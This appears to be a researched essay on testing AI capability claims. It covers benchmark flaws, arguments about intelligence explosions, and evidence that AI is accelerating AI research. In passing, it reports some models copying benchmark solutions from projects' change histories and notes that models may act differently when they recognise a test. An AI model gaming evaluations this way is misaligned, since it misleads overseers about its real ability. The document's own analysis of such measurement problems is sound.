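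OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27% of the public tasks), while a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The faults included tests that were too strict, tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements.

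The top score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the benchmark has only 531 tasks left after subtracting the 200 broken ones, or 482 after subtracting 249. So the leading model must have passed at least 56 tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lax tests explain some of these passes. For others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

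OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests when its models fail them, but it published examples that any programmer can check, and lax tests and leaked answers had been inflating its models' scores. Benchmarks outside coding also contain faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the remaining tasks, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better, so some of their apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys.

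### When the model could have passed

Even on a sound test, a model may fail because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get its best performance. The prompt may have been unclear, or the model may have run out of time or lacked a tool. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do with another setup. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that changing the harness alone can change the result greatly.

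Testers can reduce the risk that a poor setup hides a model's ability. Before a measurement, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then measures the model on a separate, larger set, so that it doesn't tune the setup to the tasks that count. Afterwards it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the testers reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, which showed that their setup wasn't holding the model back.

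More time sometimes helps, as it did for KataGo, which lost less often when it searched more. But a customer needs to know what the system does within their budget, so it helps if the claim states its conditions, for example "with this harness and at most ten minutes per plan". A failure under those conditions then refutes the claim, even if the system would have succeeded with more time.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

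### A minimum test plan

Suppose a developer tells a haulage company that its new release can plan a day's deliveries unattended, with fewer than one bad plan in 100. The developer gets 20 past days of orders to practise on, and settles the prompt, the harness and the time limit. The test then needs at least six things:

1. **Named tasks.** The model plans deliveries for 300 other days, chosen at random from the company's records, which the developer has never seen.
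2. **A threshold.** A plan passes if every parcel arrives in its promised time slot and no driver exceeds the legal hours. A dispatcher checks all the failures and some of the passes by hand, in case the scoring is wrong.
3. **Repeated trials.** The 300 days are enough to show a failure rate below 1% if every plan passes. Running 60 days five times each would not be enough, because a model that fails on a certain kind of day may fail all five times. The company also reruns 30 of the days five times with the orders reworded, to check consistency.
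4. **Retests of old abilities.** The new release repeats every task that the previous one handled, such as rerouting a van after a breakdown, and the company compares the two task by task.
5. **Adversarial search.** Two people spend two weeks looking for orders that a human planner could handle and the model can't. They may query the model as often as they like. After any repair, they search again.
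6. **A stated failure condition.** Before the test, both sides write down which results would count against the claim.

Seven or more bad plans in the 300 days would be good grounds for rejecting the claim, because a true failure rate of 1% would produce that many only about 3% of the time. With no bad plans, the claim passes this part of the test. Between one and six would leave it undecided, and the company would have to test more days.

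The company should also decide in advance what counts as a failed retest and as a successful attack. It might reject the claim if the new release fails at least four times out of five on any task that the old one always completed, or if the searchers find a type of order that produces a bad plan more than half the time. If they find nothing, the company has learned only that two people couldn't break the system in two weeks, so it should report their effort with the result. If the developer then changes the prompt or asks for a longer time limit, the company tests the new setup on 300 new days.

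## Do arguments for an intelligence explosion say what will increase?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of these activities. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

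### From all activities to one

Good's premise covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of them, designing machines. The first machine surpasses people at design because, by definition, it surpasses them at all intellectual activities. Each later machine has to be a better designer than the last or the process stops, but it doesn't have to be better at law, music or planning deliveries. Improvement at design therefore doesn't imply improvement at everything. If the later machines improved only at design, it would be unclear whether their intelligence was exploding or just that one skill.

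Good also compares the machine with a single person, but large teams design computers, and they build on decades of other people's work. A machine could be a better designer than any one person and still be unable to improve on itself, because the team that built it was also better than any one person. Good's defenders can reasonably answer that many copies of the machine could work as a team too, but the argument then depends on how many copies the available hardware can run.

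The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity*. He reasons that if a machine is more intelligent than people, it can design a more intelligent machine than people can. People designed the first such machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. For these steps to lead to much greater intelligence, Chalmers needs a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% increase instead led to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on, machines that started at 100 would never get past about 121.

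This version assumes that every system has an intelligence score, and Chalmers warns that changing the scale can make the argument fail. Suppose that people score 100, each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times the human score. Machines reach that score in 49 generations. Now replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, so that people score 2 and superintelligence requires 200. The same series of machines would need about 4,800 generations. The percentage gain would shrink with each generation, so the proportionality thesis would be false even though the machines had not changed.

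Chalmers's solution is to accept only measures that roughly match our intuitive sense of intelligence. That would rule out absurd scales but leave many others to choose from. Most people can tell which of two chess programs is better, but few have any intuition about whether the better one is 10% or 50% more intelligent.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers then tried to do without a measure of intelligence by using two capacities instead, one that amplifies itself (G) and one that we care about (H). His examples are programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

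His conditions use what he calls parameters, which are functions that give every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter measures a capacity if it gives system a a higher number than system b exactly when a has more of the capacity. He then defines the following:

- G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x is capable of giving to a system it creates.
- A system is downstream from x if it comes from a series of systems that starts with x, in which each creates the next and G always increases.
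- G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever G(a) > G(b), the ratio G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every value y, there is a value z such that every system with G above z has H above y. (Systems with G above z must also be possible.)

The argument has two premises:

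1. G is self-amplifying relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us.

It follows that, "absent defeaters", there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. Defeaters are things that stop systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Suppose that people have a programming score of 100 and can create a system that scores 110. This system scores 1.1 times as much as people do, so by strict tracking it can create a system that scores at least 1.1 times as much as the best system people can create, which is at least 121. The next system can create one that scores at least 133, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which eventually passes any number. By loose tracking, H also eventually passes any number.

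The argument is valid, and Chalmers shows that weaker premises would be enough. G needs to keep amplifying itself only for enough generations to get far beyond people. G also doesn't have to track H directly, as long as it tracks the capacity to create systems with H. For example, better designers may be better at creating happy systems even if they aren't happier themselves.

### Does it matter that G is blank?

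An obvious complaint is that Chalmers leaves the important parts unspecified, namely the quantity G, the ability H, and the relation between them. The phrase "absent defeaters" seems to make this worse, because a prediction that holds unless something prevents it is very hard to refute.

The complaint about defeaters is mostly unfair. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater. If better programmers were no better at creating programmers, this would refute the first premise. He admits that the line between defeaters and refutations is blurry for limited resources. A shortage of computer chips might stop systems from using a capacity they have, or it might mean that they never had it. Someone whose predicted explosion fails to arrive could exploit this ambiguity by blaming the shortage.

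The argument is valid even if G is left unspecified. It shows, without any observations, that any two capacities that meet its conditions will grow together. But the claim that such a pair exists has the same form as "better at something", so it can't be refuted by finding pairs that fail the conditions, however many are tested.

*The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers's answer to 26 commentaries, doesn't settle on a quantity either. To a critic who thought that intelligence depends on understanding, Chalmers replied that the argument works just as well if intelligence means understanding. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans, and Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. These replies defend the argument's form well, but they don't show that any particular capacity meets its conditions. Chalmers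 was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it.

The reply also contains a parody that shows why the argument's form isn't enough. A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley had remarked that what goes for designing machines may also go for teaching people. Chalmers then imagined a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suspected that the limits of the brain would lead to diminishing returns. He could raise these doubts because the parody names a capacity we know something about, whereas nobody could raise them about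 a capacity called only G.

To observe whether programming ability amplifies itself, researchers would have to specify at least five things:

- which programming tasks count, and how to score them;
- why the ratio between two scores means something, since strict tracking compares ratios;
- whether "us" means one programmer or a whole company;
- how much time, computing and human help a system may use to create another;
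- which ability H is, and what standard of performance counts as far beyond people.

G′ would be especially hard to measure because it is the best that a system could create, and testers see only what it did create. A success shows that G′ is at least as high as what the system created, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the system's full ability.

The scale for G needs a justification because a convenient scale can make almost any series of improvements look explosive. For the machines whose scores level off near 121, someone could rescore the successive generations as 110, 121, 133 and so on. The order would stay the same, but the scores would grow forever. Chalmers mentions that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity, which would rule out this rescoring if we knew what those degrees were.

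A well-chosen H provides a partial check on the scale used for G. Suppose H is the number of parcels that ten vans deliver on time when they follow a system's plans. Relabelling the scale for G won't raise that number. If G rises sharply while H stays flat, either the scale for G is misleading or G has nothing to do with delivering parcels.

### Naming the quantity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) says that a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity, claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and claim that this will lead to a fundamental break in human history. The quantity he discusses is general intelligence. He accepts for the sake of argument that the concept makes sense and focuses on whether such growth is likely.

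Thorstad applies the first requirement to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can make the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. The example therefore supports a claim about design ability, not intelligence.

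If the quantity is design ability, the machines Turing designed would have to be good designers themselves for the example to work, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything. Thorstad adds that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It gives little reason to expect proportionate gains over many generations.

Some other capacity could still amplify itself despite these objections. But the objections show that when two quantities are both called intelligence, evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other.

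### Faster or more intelligent?

There is also an explosion argument about computing speed, a specific quantity that people can measure. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and machines then take over the research. The machines' first doubling also takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or four years, by which time speed would be infinite. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. Physical limits would stop the process earlier.

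In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society simulated on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Their activity soon becomes too fast for people outside to follow, and Hutter doubts that those people could recognise it as intelligence.

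He also asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if both always give the same answers but one is faster. Perfect play is easy to learn in noughts and crosses, so a machine a million times faster would not play better. In chess, perfect play exists in theory but would take far too much computing, so a faster machine can still play better.

Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in those 50 years. He reasonably asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by intelligence.

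Enough speed can look very much like intelligence. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and leaving it "as a matter for stipulation" which of the two counts as an increase in intelligence.

Naming a capability and its standard includes saying whether speed counts. If a haulage company's vans leave at seven in the morning, a planner that finishes at noon fails, and making it fast enough to finish by seven improves its ability to do the job. If the standard requires only a good plan, however long it takes, extra speed doesn't improve that ability.

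### Narrowing the claim to prediction

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a simple equation for the growth of intelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no units for these or for intelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, but Benthall argues that only the domains that help a system improve itself matter for an explosion. Good also moves from all intellectual activities to one, designing machines, but Benthall narrows the claim deliberately and keeps it narrow.

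The task he chooses is prediction, because many other abilities, such as hacking and manipulating people, partly depend on it. He models a predictor as a system that starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Such a system can improve in four ways, and Benthall looks for a limit to each:

- It can calculate the updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
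- It can calculate them faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but it can't choose one intelligently, since the prior is whatever it believed before it saw any data.
- It can get better data, but it has to interact with the world to do so.

Benthall concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting its own software, and that worries about one are misplaced.

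Narrowing intelligence to prediction is more convincing than the conclusion drawn from it. A limit stops progress only when a system gets close to it, and perfect updating takes far too much computation for most real problems, so there may be enormous room for better approximations. A system that can't choose its own prior can still use what it has learned to choose one for its successor. But these weaknesses are much easier to see in an argument about prediction than in one about intelligence.

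Benthall also considers what would happen if systems became harder to improve as they became more intelligent. With I for intelligence and positive constants a, b, c and d, his model is

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d).

As I grows, its rate of increase approaches a/c, so intelligence rises at a steady speed and Benthall concludes that there is no explosion. But this conclusion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If I rises by the same amount each year, e^I is multiplied by the same factor each year, so it grows exponentially. On that scale, the system would be undergoing an intelligence explosion as Benthall himself describes it in his account of Bostrom.

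### Linear and exponential at once

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this problem affects most claims about the rate of AI progress. One of his examples is chess, where Elo ratings are designed so that the difference between two players' ratings determines their odds of winning. If we ignore draws, a player who leads by d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1.

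Suppose a chess program starts out equal to an opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 100 Elo points a year. Its odds against that opponent grow by a factor of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, each year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
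| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, progress looks steady when measured by Elo, exponential by the odds of winning, and almost stopped by the share of games won.

This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and he challenges believers in the singularity to name a measure that grows exponentially. The program's odds of beating a fixed opponent are such a measure. He could fairly ask why odds should represent intelligence, but the same question applies to Elo. Someone who wants to know how many games the program will win has a reason to use the last column, at least until the program wins nearly all of them.

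Some conclusions stay true on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. For example, changing to such a scale doesn't affect which of two systems scores higher, or whether every new program beats the last one.

A prediction of infinite growth by a certain date also still holds under many changes of scale. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. If the score starts at 100, its base-10 logarithm rises from 2 to 2.3, then to 5, and still approaches infinity at 18 months. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If a quantity becomes infinite by a given date on one measure, it also does so on any similar measure.

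Two similar measures of machine intelligence can both show an increase but differ in almost everything else about its growth, including whether it is faster than exponential. Suppose a score grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continues, the score after t months is roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential growth. The logarithm of the score grows only as 0.05t², which is slower than exponential.

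The prediction that holds up best, that a measure of AI will reach infinity, is one that almost nobody means literally. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. People who use such models usually think the models will stop fitting before then, when machines run into some limit. People could instead observe a period of unusually fast growth, but whether growth looks unusually fast depends on the scale used to measure it.

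### Infinity at 100 per cent

Some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a system answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. If each question takes an hour, the average time between failures is one hour divided by the share of wrong answers.

| Month | Correct answers | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
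| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The time between failures has a singularity in month ten, while accuracy reaches 100%. These measures are not similar in Ord's sense, because one has no upper limit and the other does. Hutter had given the same kind of example for chess, imagining a program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. He showed that the transformed score 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite when the program reaches 1. He thought the original scale was more plausible, since an almost perfect program has very little left to gain.

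Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity". He borrows the term from physics, where the equations first used for black holes gave infinite values at the event horizon. Physicists later showed that these infinite values came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like time between failures. If a model never failed at the kind of task METR uses, its horizon would be infinite however long the tasks were, but it could still be bad at learning new things or at other kinds of tasks. Rapid growth in the horizon is good evidence of progress on the kind of task METR uses. An infinite horizon would show that a system had mastered that kind of task, which would be impressive but very different from infinite intelligence.

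A narrow measure can also rise without a broad one. Ord suggests that a system with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at tasks where there is no clear way to check the quality of its work. Computing efficiency could then explode while broader ability levelled off. In Chalmers's terms, G (computing efficiency) would amplify itself but would not loosely track H (broader ability).

### Timing the loop

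Ord also identifies the generation time, which can be measured without a scale of intelligence. It is the length of one round of the loop in which AI systems help to build better ones. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A measure can become infinite by a certain date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit in before it, as they do in Solomonoff's argument. Even a fixed gain in each round would then make the measure infinite.

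Ord thinks generation times are unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He says a round takes decades if it means designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, and months if it means designing a better way to train models. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. These reports would be useful because people can time a training run without agreeing on what intelligence is, though they would still have to agree on when a round begins and ends.

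A short generation time doesn't show that anything important is improving. An agent that rewrites the software around its own model could finish a generation in seconds, but Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if the model never changes.

### Has it begun?

Chalmers's argument is valid even if G is unspecified, but nobody can check that G is growing without knowing what it is. Even with a well-chosen measure, it would be hard to tell early on whether an explosion had begun. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about how returns will change, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because returns that look explosive now may fall later and weak returns may recover. He still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as some evidence against it. His point about limited periods agrees with Thorstad's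 complaint that Chalmers relied on a single moment in the history of computing, although Ord takes the possibility of an explosion much more seriously than Thorstad does.

Thorstad uses world population to show the risk of extrapolating from past growth. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time its growth seemed to fit an exponential or even steeper curve. A famous model from 1960 implied that, if the trend continued, the population would be infinite by 2026. The trend didn't continue, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Everyone can see that the 1960 projection failed because it was about a specific quantity and a specific date.

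The most serious objection to requiring a named quantity is that people often recognise a process by how it works. A doctor can diagnose an infection by finding the bacteria, without first choosing a measure of how ill the patient is. Similarly, someone could say that an intelligence explosion has begun because AI systems are now helping to design their successors, whatever the right measure of intelligence is.

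This is a good reason to say that recursive self-improvement has begun, if the systems really are contributing, but it isn't enough to show that an explosion has begun. Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement for everything from systems that give human researchers a little help to systems that do all the work, including cases where the gains quickly fade. Similarly, a doctor who finds bacteria has to track something that changes, such as the patient's temperature or the number of bacteria, to find out whether the infection will spread.

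A defender could rightly add that a real explosion would be obvious. If machines cured most diseases and redesigned every factory within a year, no one would ask which benchmark scores had improved, just as no one needs a list of abilities to rank a ten-year-old above a toddler. But people who say the explosion has just begun mean a much earlier stage, when systems are still good at some tasks and bad at others, and different measures give different answers.

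Physicists can tell when a nuclear chain reaction has become self-sustaining by checking whether each fission leads, on average, to at least one more. A comparable claim about AI would be that each of the next five systems can build a successor at least 10% better at a stated set of design tasks, on a stated scale, with no more human help or computing than the previous system had. If the third system's best successor were only 2% better, the claim would be false, even if that successor excelled at other tasks, such as chess.

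## How is the claim that AI is speeding up AI research tested?

Researchers test it by looking at one capability, AI research, and comparing how fast AI improves now with how fast it improved before. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers described an intelligence explosion in these narrower terms. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises their paper, they mean a period in which "years of AI progress are compressed into months or less".

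Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. The researchers who warn of an "intelligence explosion" argue that a developer could copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions more. If the copies then helped to build better successors, this workforce would grow again. The researchers don't treat this outcome as certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists what they think could prevent it: too little computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

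### How much is a year of progress?

In this definition, "a year of AI progress" has to mean the amount AI improved in some typical past year, so someone must choose both the measure and the year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by about 14 points a year, three years of progress in three months would be a gain of about 42 points. Ord showed that another scale could give a different ratio for the same systems.

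The words "years" and "months" also cover a wide range. Two years of progress in 11 months is 2.2 times the old pace, while five years in two months is 30 times. Olson reports a scenario in which a year's advances take a matter of weeks, and four weeks would make that 13 times the old pace. A doubling of the pace would fall just short of the lowest of these figures and far short of the other two.

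The paper calls on governments to make companies report four indicators: how far AI has automated their research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Only the pace of progress could show an acceleration by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes further indicators, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital rather than labour. An auditor could check the budget figure without assessing intelligence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence about automation currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

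The companies use several measures, and most of them could not show that progress has failed to speed up.

| Measure | Quantity | Who measures it | Result that would show no acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research work that Claude "leads" | Claude models | None; a flat share shows only that automation has stalled |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Success on research tasks that take people hours or days | OpenAI | None; more failures would show only a weaker assistant |
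| Training-code task | How many times faster a model makes the code run | Anthropic | None for research as a whole; a flat result shows no gain on this task |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | Rise in benchmark scores per year | Anthropic, with outside analysis by METR | Scores rise no faster than before |
| Anthropic's twofold threshold | Speed-up in progress that AI causes | Anthropic, with outside review by METR | Progress is no faster than it would be without AI |

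### The share that Claude leads

Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work while a person directs it closely. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works entirely alone. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

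To build the index, Anthropic needed a detailed list of what its researchers do. Epoch AI had explained that existing lists are too broad. O*NET, a database of American occupations, covers the whole job of a computer research scientist in 15 tasks. Anthropic instead collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, one Claude model investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate one assigned the automation levels.

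The obvious worry is that Claude is grading its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. But if Anthropic rated both months the same way, a generous grader would have inflated both figures, so generosity alone can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The exact percentage is less certain, because weighting the tasks by hours, cost or importance to the next model would change it.

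A bigger limitation is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. Claude could lead 26% of the research without speeding it up, if it were as slow as the people it replaced or the tasks were unimportant. Progress could also speed up while the share stayed at 26%, if Claude got better at the tasks it already leads. IFP, a policy think tank, judges that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automation, but that people know much less about how much acceleration will follow.

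Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a model that builds its successor without human help. This hasn't happened, since nothing has reached level 5. But the index is good evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun in the broader sense that Ord uses.

### Help from people

OpenAI describes its systems by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

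How much direction the intern needs makes a large difference. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September article by Help Net Security, reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. If success means finishing unaided, fewer than half of those tasks count. Both ways of counting are reasonable. A researcher who spends ten minutes helping with a six-hour task still saves most of a day, but nobody could leave the system to run a laboratory overnight.

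Anthropic also uses a much narrower test, in which a model is given code that trains an AI model and has to make that code run faster. Its models' speed-up has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. This is a good capability claim because anyone with the code and the same hardware can check it by timing the code. But it doesn't show that research has sped up nearly as much.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 20 of them go on running training code. Making the code 3 times as fast shortens the project to about 87 days. Making it 52 times as fast shortens it to just over 80, because the other 80 days remain. The improvement from 3 to 52 therefore saves about six days. (It is worth more if the researchers use the faster code to run experiments they couldn't otherwise have afforded.)

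Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much the whole process can. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). As the amount of code grew, people's ability to review it became the constraint, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

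The law can also be applied in the other direction, from the amount of code to the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argued that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only so far. A reader of his essay gave the example of people who spend half their time coding, with every piece of code needing a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could at most double their output. A company that produces far more than double the code has either loosened the bottleneck or written a lot of code that adds little. The amount of code alone doesn't show which. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

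In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. It looked instead at internal evidence, which outsiders could not check at the time.

### Two years of progress in one

METR began an outside check in August and published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

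METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", not work where success depends on taste or on choosing the right problem, so it is a claim about a broad but named set of capabilities.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A ratio of 1 would have meant no acceleration, so this measure could have contradicted the claim. The ratio was also higher than at least one forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

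The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR said that gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the pace. A jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same gain over one year. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year, a single jump of 9 points brings the gain to 19, as does a pace 1.9 times as fast, but only the faster pace would continue the next year. The three unreleased models that METR examined stayed on the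 steeper line, which favours a lasting change, though a few months of data can't settle the question.

### How much of it is due to AI?

A faster pace of research doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

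The 80% figure is the judgement of METR, a well-informed outside group, and not the result of an experiment. METR's own members disagreed about parts of it, and readers can't retrace most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which is a reasonable motive for the redactions.

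Some of the public evidence is weak. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR had criticised this kind of evidence in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little information, partly because people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up.

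A company could get better evidence by running an experiment. It could list 200 similar research projects, give the newest model to a random half, and compare how long the two halves take to reach the same result. The comparison would be imperfect because the teams share code and ideas, but it would separate the model's effect from the effects of hiring and new data.

### Has the pace crossed Anthropic's line?

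Anthropic plans to strengthen security and monitor its own research more closely if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The claim that AI has reached this threshold comes close to being testable.

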